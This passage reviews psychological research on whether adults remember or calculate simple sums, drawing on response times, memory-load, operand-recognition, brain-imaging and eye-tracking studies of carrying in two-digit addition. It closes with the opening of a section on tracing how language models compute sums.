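Of the 18 sums for which Uittenhove and colleagues found no rise in response times, 12 have totals of 9 or 10, and without those 12 there is hardly any plateau. But if the 12 are easy because of their connection with 10, the plateau provides little evidence about a limit of four. The evidence for this connection is mixed. Across all 90 students, 4 + 5 took 957 milliseconds and 3 + 4 took 1,071, which is surprising if times simply grow with the numbers. However, the Canadians' times did not drop at 9 (784 milliseconds, against 775 for totals of 8),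 so the drop may be peculiar to the students in Geneva.

Children offer another way to look for the limit. Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016), in *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, reasoned that if adults count automatically, children should show the same process, only slower. The ten-year-olds' response times on very small sums did follow a pattern similar to the adults', but they were longer and rose more steeply. However, the experiment used only sums with both numbers up to 4, so it couldn't show whether anything changes at 5.

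Andras and Macizo (2026) found that response times for non-tie sums increased with problem size in both first and sixth graders. They consider this inconsistent with Uittenhove and colleagues' theory that people use different processes for very small and slightly larger sums, and closer to the retrieval accounts. The result mainly casts doubt on the limit of four for fast counting. Fast counting could still occur without that limit, but its speed would need a new explanation, because the speed was supposed to come from handling only as many items as attention can hold at once.

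### Baroody's alternative to both

Arthur Baroody had argued since 1983 that adults' speed might come from faster procedures instead of a store of facts. His proposal, which is broader than compacted counting, is that children learn rules and principles that replace slow counting and become automatic with practice. One such rule is that adding 1 to a number gives the next number in the counting sequence. A person who knows it doesn't need to store 6 + 1 and 8 + 1 as separate facts.

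Baroody and others reported in 2015 that young children who practised some sums of this kind also improved on new ones, as they would if they had learned a rule. Chen and Campbell accept this for children who are still learning but doubt that it applies to adults, who may have since memorised the answers. In *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, Baroody replied that their evidence for stored facts is not clear-cut and that important questions remain open.

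His position doesn't depend on tokens or a limit of four, so it could be right even if Uittenhove and colleagues' model is wrong. Response times are even less useful for testing it, because both retrieval and a rule for adding 1 may take about as long for 8 + 1 as for 6 + 1. The nearly flat times for these sums in the Geneva study fit both explanations.

### Adding letters

Adults have known 3 + 2 for so long that nobody can observe how they learned to answer it quickly. In alphabet arithmetic, researchers can follow the learning from the start. People solve problems such as A + 3 = D, where the answer is the letter three places after A. At first they have to count through the alphabet, and their response times rise steeply with the number added. If they come to remember the answers, this rise should disappear.

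In 1991 Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp trained adults for 12 days on 40 problems, which involved adding 2, 3, 4 or 5 to each of ten letters. By the last session, response times no longer rose reliably with the number added. The rise returned on the thirteenth day, when people switched to ten new letters, so they seemed to have learned particular answers rather than a faster way of counting.

Thevenot and others challenged this result in 2020. In their experiments, the line flattened because a minority of people became unusually fast on the problems with the largest number. Without those problems, response times at the end of training still rose with the number being added. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic rely on the same cognitive mechanisms?*, then asked 17 adults to say the answers aloud, with numbers to add from 2 to 6. Earlier studies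 had mostly asked people to judge completed problems as true or false.

| Session | Rise per letter, all problems | Rise per letter, without the +6 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 ms | 411 ms |
| 6 | 146 ms | 228 ms |
| 12 | 86 ms | 165 ms |

Ten of the 17 people developed a lasting drop in their response times for the +6 problems, probably because they had memorised the answers on purpose to avoid the longest counts. This is a problem for Logan's theory of practice, in which every encounter with a problem leaves a trace in memory. People had met the +6 problems exactly as often as the other problems, so the traces alone should not have produced a drop for the +6 problems in particular.

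The other problems gave no sign of a complete change to memory. Longer training did not produce one in the 2020 research either, where the rise in response time per letter was no smaller after 25 sessions than after 12. But 165 milliseconds per letter is much slower than compacted counting. It is close to the speed at which adults count silently, which people would presumably notice themselves doing.

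The decline from 411 to 165 milliseconds doesn't show that people counted faster, either, because it would also occur if they kept counting at their original speed but remembered the answer on 60% of trials. Dewi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out some movement towards retrieval.

Defenders of retrieval also have evidence from problems that add numbers to letters. In 1995 Jane Zbrodoff used such problems to separate how often people practise a problem from how much it overlaps with others, since the two usually go together in arithmetic. Problems such as M + 2, M + 3 and M + 4 share a letter and can interfere with one another, while A + 2, D + 3 and H + 4 do not. She found that unequal practice and interference together produced a problem-size effect, and concluded that people were retrieving the answers, not counting. Her experiment supports the claim that memory can produce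 such an effect, but it does not show whether memory does so for 3 + 2.

### What would separate counting from retrieval

Both accounts can explain rising response times, so timing the same sums more precisely is unlikely to settle the dispute. Some researchers use other measures, such as how well people recognise the two numbers after adding them. Another approach is to test whether practising one sum helps with another. Practising 4 + 3 should also speed up other sums solved by the same procedure, such as 3 + 2, if it makes that procedure faster, but not if it only strengthens the memory that 4 + 3 = 7.

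In 2014, Campbell and Leah Beech tested whether practising some additions made Canadian students faster at others. It did not, even when every problem involved adding 1, where compacted counting would need the least work. Practising 0 + 3 did speed up 0 + 8, which people solve by a rule, so the method can detect a general gain. Later experiments repeated both results, and in 2016 Campbell and others found that practice at counting through the alphabet does carry over to new problems. Chen and Campbell regard these results as strong evidence that adults retrieve small sums from memory.

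The best evidence in the dispute is that practising some sums does not make people faster at others. A defender of counting can reply that after thousands of repetitions, the count may already be as fast as it can get, so a few more would help neither the practised sums nor the others. Chen and Campbell answer that people do get faster when they see the same sum again, even one that involves adding 1, so there is room for improvement. But people might get faster only at reading the familiar problem or saying the familiar answer, which would not help with a new sum even if they solved both by counting.

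Interference between operations is also relevant to whether people retrieve small sums from memory or count quickly. Among Canadians, practising 2 × 3 slows the answer to 2 + 3, as if strengthening one fact had suppressed the other. Practising additions of 1 also slows the matching multiplications by 1, whereas practising problems that people solve by rule has no such effect. Chinese adults show no slowing on small non-tie sums after practising multiplication, and Campbell and others have suggested that these adults may use fast procedures. Chen and Campbell also offer another explanation, that Chinese schools teach multiplication facts in a fixed order, with the smaller number first, which may keep them more separate from addition facts in memory. People with different schooling may also have learned to solve the same sum in different ways.

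As of 2026, the specific model with tokens and a limit of four looks doubtful, and retrieval is a simpler explanation for why practice on some sums doesn't carry over to others. The broader possibility, that some answers people report remembering come from a fast procedure, remains open. If it is true, LeFevre and colleagues' percentages for retrieval would be too high, and Geary and Wiley's comparison of younger and older adults' retrieval speeds might partly have compared their counting speeds.

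A decisive experiment would need problems whose answers people could not have learned. Researchers could train adults on part of an unfamiliar sequence until they said the answers just came to mind and their response times rose by only a few tens of milliseconds per step. They would then test them on problems left out of the training but from the same part of the sequence, such as C + 3 for people who had practised C + 2, C + 4 and D + 3. If people had been retrieving answers, they would have to count out C + 3 slowly and knowingly. If they had developed compacted counting, they would answer it about as fast as the practised problems and mistakenly say that they remembered it.

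## Checks that use memory load, operand recognition and brain activity

Someone who counts too fast to notice will honestly report remembering the answer, and response times can't reveal the mistake if either counting or memory could explain them. If people judge their strategy by how long they took, their reports add little to the response times. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of calculation by giving people a second task to do during the arithmetic, testing how well they recognise the numbers they have just added, and recording brain activity.

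### Counting while saying letters

Working memory lets people hold and use a limited amount of information for a few seconds. Psychologists often distinguish the phonological loop, which retains words through silent repetition, from the central executive, which directs attention. Someone who counts to solve 5 + 4 must track the number just reached and how many counts remain, usually in inner speech. If a second task occupies either part of working memory, each count should take longer, so the task should slow 5 + 4 more than 5 + 1. Recalling an answer requires no such tracking, so the second task should not slow larger sums more than smaller ones.

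In 2002 a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University tested this prediction with 34 undergraduates, who judged whether sums such as 4 + 3 = 8 were true or false. In one condition they worked silently. In another they repeated a letter aloud whenever they heard a click, about every 0.9 seconds. In the third they said letters from A to F in random order in time with the clicks, which demands attention as well as inner speech. After every answer, they described how they had reached it. On true equations, their response times rose by these amounts for each unit of the smaller addend:

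| Second task | Reported counting | Reported retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 ms | 52 ms |
| Repeating one letter | 233 ms | 58 ms |
| Saying random letters | 280 ms | 63 ms |

Saying letters made each count much slower when students reported counting, but had almost no effect on the rise in response time when they reported retrieval. If students who reported counting had in fact remembered the answer, the two sets of results should have looked alike. Counting also interfered with saying the letters. When students repeated a letter, they produced 98% of the expected letters on retrieval trials but only 85% on counting trials.

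The results for false equations were less clear. Repeating a letter raised the time per count from 182 to 414 milliseconds. Random letters, supposedly the harder task, raised it only to 289, and that increase was not statistically reliable. The estimates are rough because students reported counting on only about one trial in seven. In the silent condition, that gives about five counting trials for each true equation, and these did not always come from the same students.

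The experiment also provides evidence against the idea that people infer their strategy from their speed. Saying random letters slowed reported retrieval on true equations by about 300 milliseconds, perhaps because it interfered with comparing the answers and choosing a button. If students had called every slow answer a calculation, they should then have reported more calculation. But reports of counting fell from 14% to 12%, and reports of decomposition rose only from 11% to 12%. The students might have allowed for the distraction, but they can't have been using a fixed time limit to decide which strategy to report.

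The nearly constant rise for reported retrieval suggests that these trials involved little ordinary counting. The check could still have missed compacted counting if it needs very little attention. LeFevre, Bisanz and Mrkonjic had shown in 1988 that small sums can come to mind when nobody has asked for them. They showed undergraduates two numbers, such as 3 and 4, followed by a third, and asked only whether the third matched either of the first two. The undergraduates were slower and less accurate when rejecting 7, the sum, than when rejecting an unrelated number such as 8. Adults evidently produce some sums without deciding to, but either memory or a very fast procedure could have supplied the 7.

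### Recognising the numbers afterwards

In *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic* (2007), Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol proposed inferring a person's strategy from how well they recognise the numbers in a problem (the operands) after solving it. The test requires no strategy report and does not time the answer. To add 37 and 28, a person might add 30 and 20, hold the 50 in mind, add 7 and 8, and combine 50 and 15. Their attention moves from the operands to the parts and partial results, so they should afterwards find it harder to recognise 28. Someone who remembers that 9 + 4 = 13 doesn't split the numbers and should recognise them easily.

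In a typical trial, the word "Addition" appeared, followed by 9, 4 and 13, one at a time. The student pressed "yes" because 9 and 4 make 13. Then a 5 appeared, and the student had to say whether it was one of the first two numbers. On comparison trials, the student instead judged whether the third number lay between the first two, which involves no calculation. Two-thirds of trials ended without the memory question, so students had little reason to memorise the numbers.

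Fifty-seven French undergraduates took part in the first experiment. When they correctly recognised one of the original numbers, they took these average times:

| Numbers in the problem | After addition | After comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits, sum up to 10 | 1,180 ms | 1,127 ms | 53 ms |
| Single digits, sum of 12 or more | 1,358 ms | 1,157 ms | 201 ms |
| Two digits each | 1,562 ms | 1,185 ms | 377 ms |

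The difference for the smallest sums was not reliable. Students also recognised fewer numbers after addition, again only on the two larger kinds of problem. Thevenot and colleagues concluded that adults retrieve the smallest sums and calculate at least some of the others. This agrees with the reports collected by LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz, in which adults said they used retrieval on about 83% of sums below 10 and other procedures on about 46% of sums above 10, leaving out ties. Suggestive instructions can't explain the agreement, because the French students never described a strategy and did not know what the experiment was about.

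Memory also fades with time, and additions took longer than comparisons overall, so fading could explain some of the effect. Thevenot and colleagues reply that students had more trouble with the second number after addition even though the wait was longer after comparison. That is true if the wait is measured from when the second number left the screen (1,149 milliseconds for additions and 1,402 for comparisons). But students kept the second number on the screen longer when adding, so the wait was about 280 milliseconds longer for additions if measured from when the number first appeared. Fading over such a short interval probably explains little of the effect, but their timing argument doesn't rule it out.

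In a second experiment, Thevenot and colleagues compared 17 students who did well on an arithmetic test with 17 who did less well. The less skilled students took 1,265 milliseconds to recognise a number after single-digit sums of 12 or more, and 1,070 after comparing numbers. The skilled students took about 1,100 milliseconds after either task. Both groups were slower after two-digit additions. The researchers inferred that skilled students remember sums such as 9 + 4, while less skilled students calculate some of them. But the groups were small, and the overall test for this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

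### The cost of switching tasks

Metcalfe and Campbell (2010), in *Switch costs and the operand-recognition paradigm*, questioned whether recognition times measure memory for the numbers at all. People often take longer to start a new task after a difficult one than after an easy one. Adding 28 and 13 is harder than judging whether 20 lies between them, so people may be slower at whatever they do next.

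In a thesis experiment, Metcalfe measured this switching delay with 24 Canadian students. On some trials, the students had to say whether the last number was odd or even, instead of whether they had seen it before. Judging that 16 is even doesn't require remembering 28 and 13. Yet students took 162 milliseconds longer to make this judgment after two-digit additions than after two-digit comparisons. For recognition, the difference was 390 milliseconds. If switching adds the same delay in both tasks, it accounts for about 40% of the recognition difference.

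The other 60% looks more like poorer memory for the numbers. Addition delayed recognition of the second number by 631 milliseconds, but delayed recognition of the first by only 140. People often add 28 and 13 as 28 + 10 + 3, which breaks up the second number and leaves the first intact. A general delay from switching tasks would not explain such a large difference between the two numbers.

On single-digit sums of 12 or more, however, the Canadian students recognised the numbers about as quickly after addition as after comparison. They may have remembered most of the answers, since these sums took them only slightly longer than the smallest ones. But researchers need an independent test of reports most for single-digit sums, because it is already clear that most people calculate sums like 28 + 13.

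Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015) replied in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*. They put another task between the problem and the memory question, so that switching tasks would affect recognition equally after additions and comparisons. In three experiments, people still took longer to recognise the numbers after addition than after comparison. Thevenot and colleagues attribute the largest part of the effect to differences in strategy, which is compatible with the estimate of 60%. Both sides therefore accept that calculation affects recognition, but they disagree about whether the test is precise enough to replace reports.

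### When recognition and reports disagree

Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2010) compared the recognition test with verbal reports of subtraction strategies in *Mental subtraction in high- and lower skilled arithmetic problem solvers*. Less skilled adults had more trouble recognising the numbers after subtractions such as 11 − 7 than after comparing numbers, but skilled adults did not. Under the test's assumptions, this implies that the skilled adults remembered the answers and the less skilled adults calculated them. Yet the two groups reported retrieval about equally often. Thevenot and colleagues inferred that the recognition test had detected a difference in strategy that did not show up in the reports.

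In *Efficiency of Arithmetic Procedures Modulates the Problem-Size Effect in Subtraction*, Núñez-Peña, Colomé and Tubau suggest that the reports may have been right. The less skilled adults had more often reported counting or breaking numbers up, which leaves many numbers in working memory. The skilled adults had used more efficient procedures, such as solving 11 − 7 by thinking of 7 + 4. Both groups could therefore have calculated equally often, with different effects on their memory for the original numbers. In the researchers' own subtraction experiment, skilled and less skilled people reported the same mix of strategies and were equally fast when they reported retrieval, but the skilled people were better at procedures. This result supports their explanation, although it also relies on reports. If an efficient calculation may have little effect on memory for the original numbers, then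 recognizing them normally after a problem is weak evidence of retrieval.

Metcalfe found another disagreement between reports and the recognition test when comparing addition with multiplication. In one experiment, 48 students solved either additions or multiplications. They reported procedures on 23% of additions but only 9% of multiplications, yet took almost the same time to recognise a number afterwards (1,083 and 1,081 milliseconds). A second experiment, in which 24 students solved both kinds of problem, gave a similar result. Metcalfe concluded that the recognition test had missed a real difference in strategy and could not replace reports.

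Another analysis in the thesis supports the students' reports, although the recognition test could also be taken as evidence that they exaggerated how often they calculated sums. In Metcalfe's second experiment, small additions that students said they had worked out took about as long to answer as large multiplications that they said they had remembered.

| | Time to answer | Time to recognise a number |
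|---|---|---|
| Small additions, reported as worked out | 1,519 ms | 1,286 ms |
| Large multiplications, reported as remembered | 1,607 ms | 1,102 ms |

The reports therefore predicted something about the students' memory that response times did not. A similar comparison between large additions and large multiplications gave a difference of 130 milliseconds in the same direction. These comparisons included only 15 and 17 students, and 1,519 milliseconds is slow for a small addition. A lapse of attention could have delayed the answer, weakened the student's memory for the numbers and made the answer feel like a calculation. Even so, these results are better evidence for the reports than a match with response times alone.

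The table also helps explain why the recognition test found no overall difference between addition and multiplication. If calculation slows recognition by about 180 milliseconds, and students calculate 16 percentage points more often in addition, average recognition times for the two operations should differ by only about 30 milliseconds. Metcalfe used each student's median time, which a minority of slow trials affects less than the mean. Multiplication was also harder in the second experiment, so a longer task-switching delay could have hidden the difference. The recognition test may work well for problems that nearly everyone calculates but be too insensitive for the mixture of strategies that adults report on single-digit problems.

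Even among trials reported as retrieval, students took longer to recognise the numbers in the conditions where the arithmetic took longer. Metcalfe treats these trials as a single strategy and concludes that difficulty affects recognition. The results of the odd-or-even task make this plausible, but the same pattern would also appear if students had sometimes calculated the answer and reported retrieval, particularly on the harder problems.

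### Brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are most active. It is hard to combine with spoken reports because speaking moves the head and jaw, which distorts the images. Another problem, as Thevenot and colleagues point out, is that if people store arithmetic facts as verbal phrases, such as "seven plus two is nine", describing a strategy may activate some of the same language regions as retrieving a fact.

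In 2009 Roland Grabner and colleagues used fMRI to compare adults' brain activity on problems where they reported retrieving the answer and problems where they reported calculating it. The left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, was more active for reported retrieval, while a wider network of frontal and parietal regions was more active for reported calculation. In 2011 Grabner and Bert De Smedt made a similar comparison with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and can follow much faster changes than fMRI. They interpreted the differences as evidence that the reports were valid. Núñez-Peña and colleagues cite both studies in support of using reports, provided that researchers collect them properly.

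As with response times, a clear difference between two groups of trials can't show that every report in them is true, because a minority of false reports would only make the difference smaller. Researchers can't easily identify the false reports, because brain signals vary a great deal from trial to trial. Suppose that activity in some region averages 10 units when people retrieve an answer and 4 when they calculate. If single measurements typically differ from their average by 10 units (a standard deviation of 10), the best cut-off between the two averages will classify only about 62% of trials correctly, barely better than a coin toss. Averaging a hundred trials cuts the typical error to 1 unit, but the average can't show which strategy a person used on any one trial.

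Researchers also use averaging to obtain event-related potentials. They align many stretches of EEG to the same event, such as the appearance of a problem, and average them to remove unrelated activity. If they group the trials by problem size instead of by report, they may average over several strategies, as earlier researchers did with response times. In a 2011 study of event-related potentials and arithmetic skill, skilled people solved medium-sized problems as quickly as small ones, and Núñez-Peña and two other researchers inferred that they retrieved the answers to the medium-sized problems. By the time of the subtraction experiment, Núñez-Peña and colleagues considered the link between speed and strategy less clear, and asked people how they had solved each problem.

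Difficulty could produce differences in brain activity even if people always used the same strategy. People mostly report calculation on larger problems, which take more time and effort. Activity in the angular gyrus tends to fall during many kinds of demanding tasks, so higher activity there may mean only that the problem was easy. For example, an adult might remember 3 + 2 at once and 9 + 6 after some effort. Brain activity might then differ between the two sums, and if effort feels like calculation, the adult might also report different strategies, though both answers came from memory. A fairer test would compare trials on which people gave different reports but solved the same problem in about the same time, much as Metcalfe matched trials for response time. Even then, a slow retrieval and a quick calculation could require different amounts of effort.

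Studies of brain damage help show that differences between operations are not due to difficulty alone, though they do not test individual reports. Metcalfe notes that damage to language-related areas can impair multiplication while largely sparing addition, which could happen because multiplication is harder. Difficulty alone cannot, however, explain the opposite losses in two patients whom Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described in 1997. One had mainly lost facts learned by rote, and the other mainly knowledge of quantities. These cases fit people's reports that they rely more on memory for multiplication than for addition, but they cannot show whether someone who reports remembering 9 + 6 actually did.

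In 2014 Caitlin Tenison, Jon Fincham and John Anderson combined reports, response times and fMRI to classify trials as retrieval or calculation. The appeal of this approach is that three imperfect clues can be more informative together than any one alone. For example, suppose that three in four reports of retrieval are true on a certain kind of problem, so that the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of retrieval. The person's response time is twice as common in calculation as in retrieval, and the pattern of brain activity is one and a half times as common. If the clues are independent, the odds become

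(3 / 1) × (1 / 2) × (1 / 1.5) = 1

which means that retrieval and calculation are now equally likely. But the clues may not be independent. If a hard problem slows retrieval and changes brain activity as well, this sum counts the same difficulty twice as evidence of calculation.

Researchers also need some trials on which the strategy is already known, so they can learn what brain activity looks like for each strategy. If they identify those trials only from people's reports, the resulting method can become good at predicting reports without being any better at detecting when they are wrong. Problems that people have never seen before are safer examples of calculation, and thoroughly practised problems are likely examples of retrieval. But practice also makes problems easier, so differences in brain activity may reflect difficulty rather than strategy.

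## Carrying in two-digit addition

A sum such as 36 + 59 takes longer than 3 + 2 and gives people more to report. Ericsson and Simon would expect the reports to be fairly good, because people have to hold partial results in mind. Many adults say they added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens. If they did, the carry should take time and lead to characteristic mistakes, and they should look at the units digits first.

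### Three ways to add 36 and 59

The school method starts on the right. The person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes or remembers the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The answer is 95.

People often use a different method when they have no paper. For 36 + 59, they may add the tens first (30 + 50 = 80), then the units (6 + 9 = 15), and combine 80 and 15. Or they may round 59 up to 60, add it to 36 to get 96, and subtract the extra 1.

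| Method | Sums that should be slow | Likely slip on 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | Those whose units add up to 10 or more | Forgetting the carried 1: 85 |
| Tens first | Those whose units add up to 10 or more | Adding only the 5 of the 15 to 80: 85 |
| Rounding | Those with no number close to a multiple of ten | Forgetting to take away the 1: 96 |

Rounding is the easiest method to tell from the others. Someone who rounds should find 36 + 59 easier than 36 + 55, because 59 is only one short of 60. With either of the other methods, 36 + 59 should be slightly harder, because 6 + 9 is a larger sum than 6 + 5.

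The school method and the tens-first method are much more alike. Both involve adding 6 and 9 and moving a ten across, and forgetting that ten gives 85 either way. Slow responses on sums that need a carry would fit the report "I carried the one", but they would fit adding the tens first just as well. The methods differ in the order of the steps, and therefore in which partial result the person must remember while working on the rest.

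### The cost of a carry

In *A Componential Model for Mental Addition*, Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989) tried to measure how long carrying takes. They showed 23 undergraduates 800 completed additions and asked whether each was true or false. A quarter of these were made from 100 sums of two two-digit numbers, each shown once with the right answer and once with an answer that was wrong by 1, 2 or 10. On these two-digit problems, the students took 2.25 seconds on average and made errors 6.7% of the time, compared with 1.17 seconds and 2.5% on single-digit sums.

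Sums that need a carry also tend to have large units digits, which slow people down anyway. Widaman and colleagues therefore put several predictors into one equation, including the carry, the number of digits to read, and the product of the two digits in each column. The product stood for the time needed to find that column's total in memory. The sums 33 + 56 and 32 + 59 show how this can isolate the carry. They have the same tens digits, and their units digits multiply to 18, but only 2 + 9 produces a ten to carry. If 32 + 59 takes longer, the product of the units digits can't explain the difference.

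For true equations with two two-digit numbers, the best equation in milliseconds was

response time = 798 + 158 × digits read + 10.7 × product of units + 7.5 × product of tens + 245 if there is a carry

This equation, with further terms for false answers, explained 84% of the variance in average response times. The estimated time added by a carry depends on what else the equation contains. It rises to 287 milliseconds if both columns must have the same search rate, and to 352 if the smaller digit in each column replaces the product. When only one of the numbers had two digits, the estimate was 150. Equations covering several types of problem gave an estimate of just over 200 and explained about 90% of the variance, although much of that fit comes from longer problems taking more time. The evidence that carrying adds time is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate.

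The test statistics that Widaman and colleagues published imply that the equation would still explain about 82% of the differences between two-digit sums without the carry term, compared with 84% with it. The 84% therefore doesn't show that the carry explains most of those differences. The size of the units digits accounts for much of the extra time on carry problems.

The equation also gives some evidence against rounding. It predicts that 36 + 59 will take about 260 milliseconds longer than 36 + 55, whereas someone who rounds should be faster on 36 + 59. Most of the students probably did not regularly round, though a few could easily have done so without it showing in the averages.

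The evidence about the order of the steps is less direct. Widaman and colleagues assumed that students began with the units and stopped as soon as they found a wrong digit, so they could reject 36 + 59 = 94 without looking at the tens. Someone who added the tens first would save less time, because they would have done that work before finding that the 4 was wrong. A separate test of the model with complex addition also suggested that students started with the units and stopped at the first wrong digit. But the 1989 analysis built the units-first order into its equations, and Widaman and colleagues left a proper comparison with other methods to later research. The task may also have encouraged students to start with the units, because half of the wrong answers had a wrong units digit. Starting with the units has no such advantage when a person has to produce the answer instead of checking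 one.

### Keeping a partial result in mind

In *The role of short-term working memory in mental arithmetic* (1978), Graham Hitch first asked people how they solved spoken problems such as 325 + 46. They described breaking the sum into steps, though not always in the same order. If these accounts are right, people have to store some partial results while they work on other parts of the sum, and should make more mistakes the longer they store them. Hitch tested this by varying how soon people could write down part of the answer, and found that errors increased with the delay.

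This supports the claim that people work in steps, since someone who recalled the whole answer at once would have no partial result to forget. It is weaker evidence about which steps they take, because people using different methods could all forget a partial result. On 36 + 59, someone using the school method has to remember a 5 and a carried 1, while someone who starts with the tens has to remember 80.

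People also have to remember the numbers in the problem. Adams and Hitch (1997), in *Working memory and children's mental addition*, tested English- and German-speaking children aged seven to eleven. The children could add larger numbers when the numbers stayed in view. Their knowledge of addition was the same either way, so memory must have limited what they could do.

However, people may hold partial results in a different memory store from the one they use to repeat a telephone number. One patient with impaired short-term memory could repeat only three digits, yet solved spoken problems such as 173 + 68 normally. He must have either kept track of the partial results somehow or used a method that required him to keep few of them.

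Researchers also disagree about why carrying is hard. Some think people hold the carried amount in inner speech and then count the tens up by one. Others think the difficulty is in assigning digits to their places, so that the 1 in 15 is treated as a ten and added to the 3 and the 5. If the first view is right, people have something definite to report, because they would have said "carry one" to themselves. If the second is right, much of the difficulty could come from steps they do not put into words, even if they correctly report that they carried.

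### Where people look

Eye movements can provide evidence about the order of the steps without relying on what people say. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (Goettfried and Zamarian, 2025) describes a 2011 experiment in which Korbinian Moeller and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged completed sums. Some sums, such as 18 + 27, needed a carry, and others, such as 13 + 32, did not. Both examples come to 45, so the size of the answer cannot explain a difference between them.

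On carry problems, people looked longer at the units digits, especially that of the second number, and looked back more often at digits they had already read. The difference appeared the first time their eyes rested on a digit. Moeller and colleagues concluded that people add the units exactly at an early stage and so discover that they need to carry. People also looked longer at the tens digit of the proposed answer, which may reflect the carry itself, though the evidence was less clear.

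The early attention to the units fits the school method better than adding the tens first. But the longer looks could have a simpler cause, because 8 + 7 is harder than 3 + 2 whether or not anyone carries. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during two-digit addition, found that the carry effect depended on the size of the units' total. If carrying were one fixed step, the effect should be the same whether the units add up to 11 or 17, since the person carries a 1 either way. Part of the carry effect may therefore be the difficulty of adding larger digits.

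Another experiment in the review compares eye movements with people's reports. In 2007 Green, Lemaire and Dufau taught young and older adults two ways to add three-digit numbers such as 519 and 461, starting with either the units or the hundreds. They told people which method to use on some trials, and on others let them choose and report their choice.

People looked longer at the units digits when they used the units-first method, and longer at the hundreds digits when they used the other method. This was true both when they were told which method to use and when they reported choosing it themselves. The trials with a prescribed method make this a fairly strong check, because they show where people look when the researcher already knows which method they should be using. The agreement was clearer in the young adults than in the older adults, who may have reported less accurately or kept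 the two methods less separate in practice.

Young adults also chose the units-first method more often as the number of carries increased, and this method was generally slower. Some of the extra time on carry problems could therefore come from choosing this slower method, just as some of the problem-size effect comes from people calculating larger sums more often. If so, an equation like Widaman's, which assumes that everyone uses the same method, would include the time added by the change of method in its estimate of how long a carry takes.

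### Rejecting an answer without working it out

People can judge a sum without calculating it exactly. Most would reject 36 + 59 = 412 before adding 6 and 9. In 1981 Ashcraft and Stazyk found that people took longer to reject wrong answers close to the true sum, such as 4 + 8 = 13, than answers further away, such as 4 + 8 = 17.

This difference alone does not prove that they estimated, because they might have worked out 12 every time and then found it easier to distinguish from 17 than from 13. But people usually take longer to reject a false equation than to accept a true one, and Ashcraft and Stazyk found the opposite when the proposed answer was wrong by 13. Campbell and Tarling (1996), in *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification*, take this as a sign that people can notice that an answer is implausible without necessarily retrieving the correct one. People seem to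 have a rough sense of how large the answer should be, which they can use alongside exact calculation.

Widaman and colleagues deliberately left out wildly wrong answers because they wanted to study everyday addition. Their students therefore had little to gain from estimating, and the results provide almost no evidence of how often people estimate. Checking whether an answer is odd or even is another shortcut. An even number plus an odd number is always odd, so a person could reject 36 + 59 = 94 because 94 is even. This would look like fast exact calculation, even though the person had not worked out the sum.

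People can report some kinds of estimation. In a task that Goettfried and Zamarian describe, students decide whether the answer to a multiplication such as 37 × 54 is larger or smaller than a given number. Some round the numbers and multiply them, while others rely on an intuitive sense of size, which is quicker but usually less accurate. Students who round look longer at the numbers to be multiplied than at the given number, while those who judge by size divide their attention about equally.

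It is less clear whether people use a rough estimate when they have to produce an exact answer. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but the human evidence comes mainly from tasks in which people judge supplied answers. Campbell and Tarling found signs that producing an answer and judging one use memory differently. They alternated multiplications that people had to answer, such as 9 × 6, with completed ones that they had to judge, such as 4 × 9 = 36. When people gave a wrong answer, it was often the correct answer to an earlier problem. This happened about 90% more often than expected by chance if they had answered the earlier problem, but only about 13% more often if they had judged it. Campbell and Tarling concluded that people judge a completed problem more by how familiar it looks than by retrieving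 the answer and comparing it with the one shown.

That experiment used single-digit multiplication, where familiarity is a better guide than it would be for 36 + 59. Ashcraft and two colleagues had also found in 1984 that response times for simple addition followed similar equations in both tasks, which is why Widaman and colleagues thought they could use true-or-false problems. But someone who accepts 36 + 59 = 95 may have skipped steps that they would need to find the answer themselves.

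### The missing reports

Widaman and colleagues did not ask their students how they had solved each sum, so their data cannot show whether the extra 245 milliseconds for carrying occurs in people who say they carry but not in people who say they round. Hitch collected accounts, but his memory test examined errors across many problems and could not verify individual accounts. Green, Lemaire and Dufau did compare reports with behaviour trial by trial, but they offered people only two methods, which left anyone who wanted to round 519 to 520 with no way to say so.

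Studies of children have found more variety. Lemaire and Calliès reported in 2009 that elementary-school children sometimes split both numbers into tens and units and sometimes split only one. A child who splits only the second number in 36 + 59 adds 36 + 50 = 86 and then 86 + 9 = 95. An adult who used this second method might also say "I carried the one" for going from 86 past 90. The phrase would describe that step correctly but suggest the wrong method for the whole calculation.

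Nisbett and Wilson would also expect someone who did not remember how they added the numbers to describe carrying. Schools teach children to carry, so an outsider asked how people add 36 and 59 would probably mention it. An adult who describes carrying may be repeating what they learned at school.

Siegler's method of sorting response times by reported strategy would be a good way to test such reports. Researchers could ask adults to solve sums such as 36 + 53, 36 + 55 and 36 + 59. If the reports are accurate, people who say they carried should be fastest on 36 + 53, which needs no carry, and should sometimes forget the carry in 36 + 59 and answer 85. People who say they rounded should be faster on 36 + 59 than on 36 + 55, and should sometimes answer 96 to 36 + 59 because they forget to subtract 1 after adding 60. The researchers would also need to record which digits people looked at first,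 to distinguish the school method from adding the tens first.

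## How language models add and how they say they add

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model while it adds 36 and 59, then compare the record with the explanation the model gives. They have no such record for an adult, so they can't directly observe whether the person carried a ten. The model's record is hard to interpret because it consists of an enormous quantity of numbers.

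### Tracing an answer back through the model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new text one token at a time. Each new token takes one forward pass, in which numbers representing the text go through the model's layers in order and come out as a score for every possible next token. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each position. If an answer such as 95 is a single token, the model has to produce it in one pass and cannot write down the 5 before working out the tens digit.

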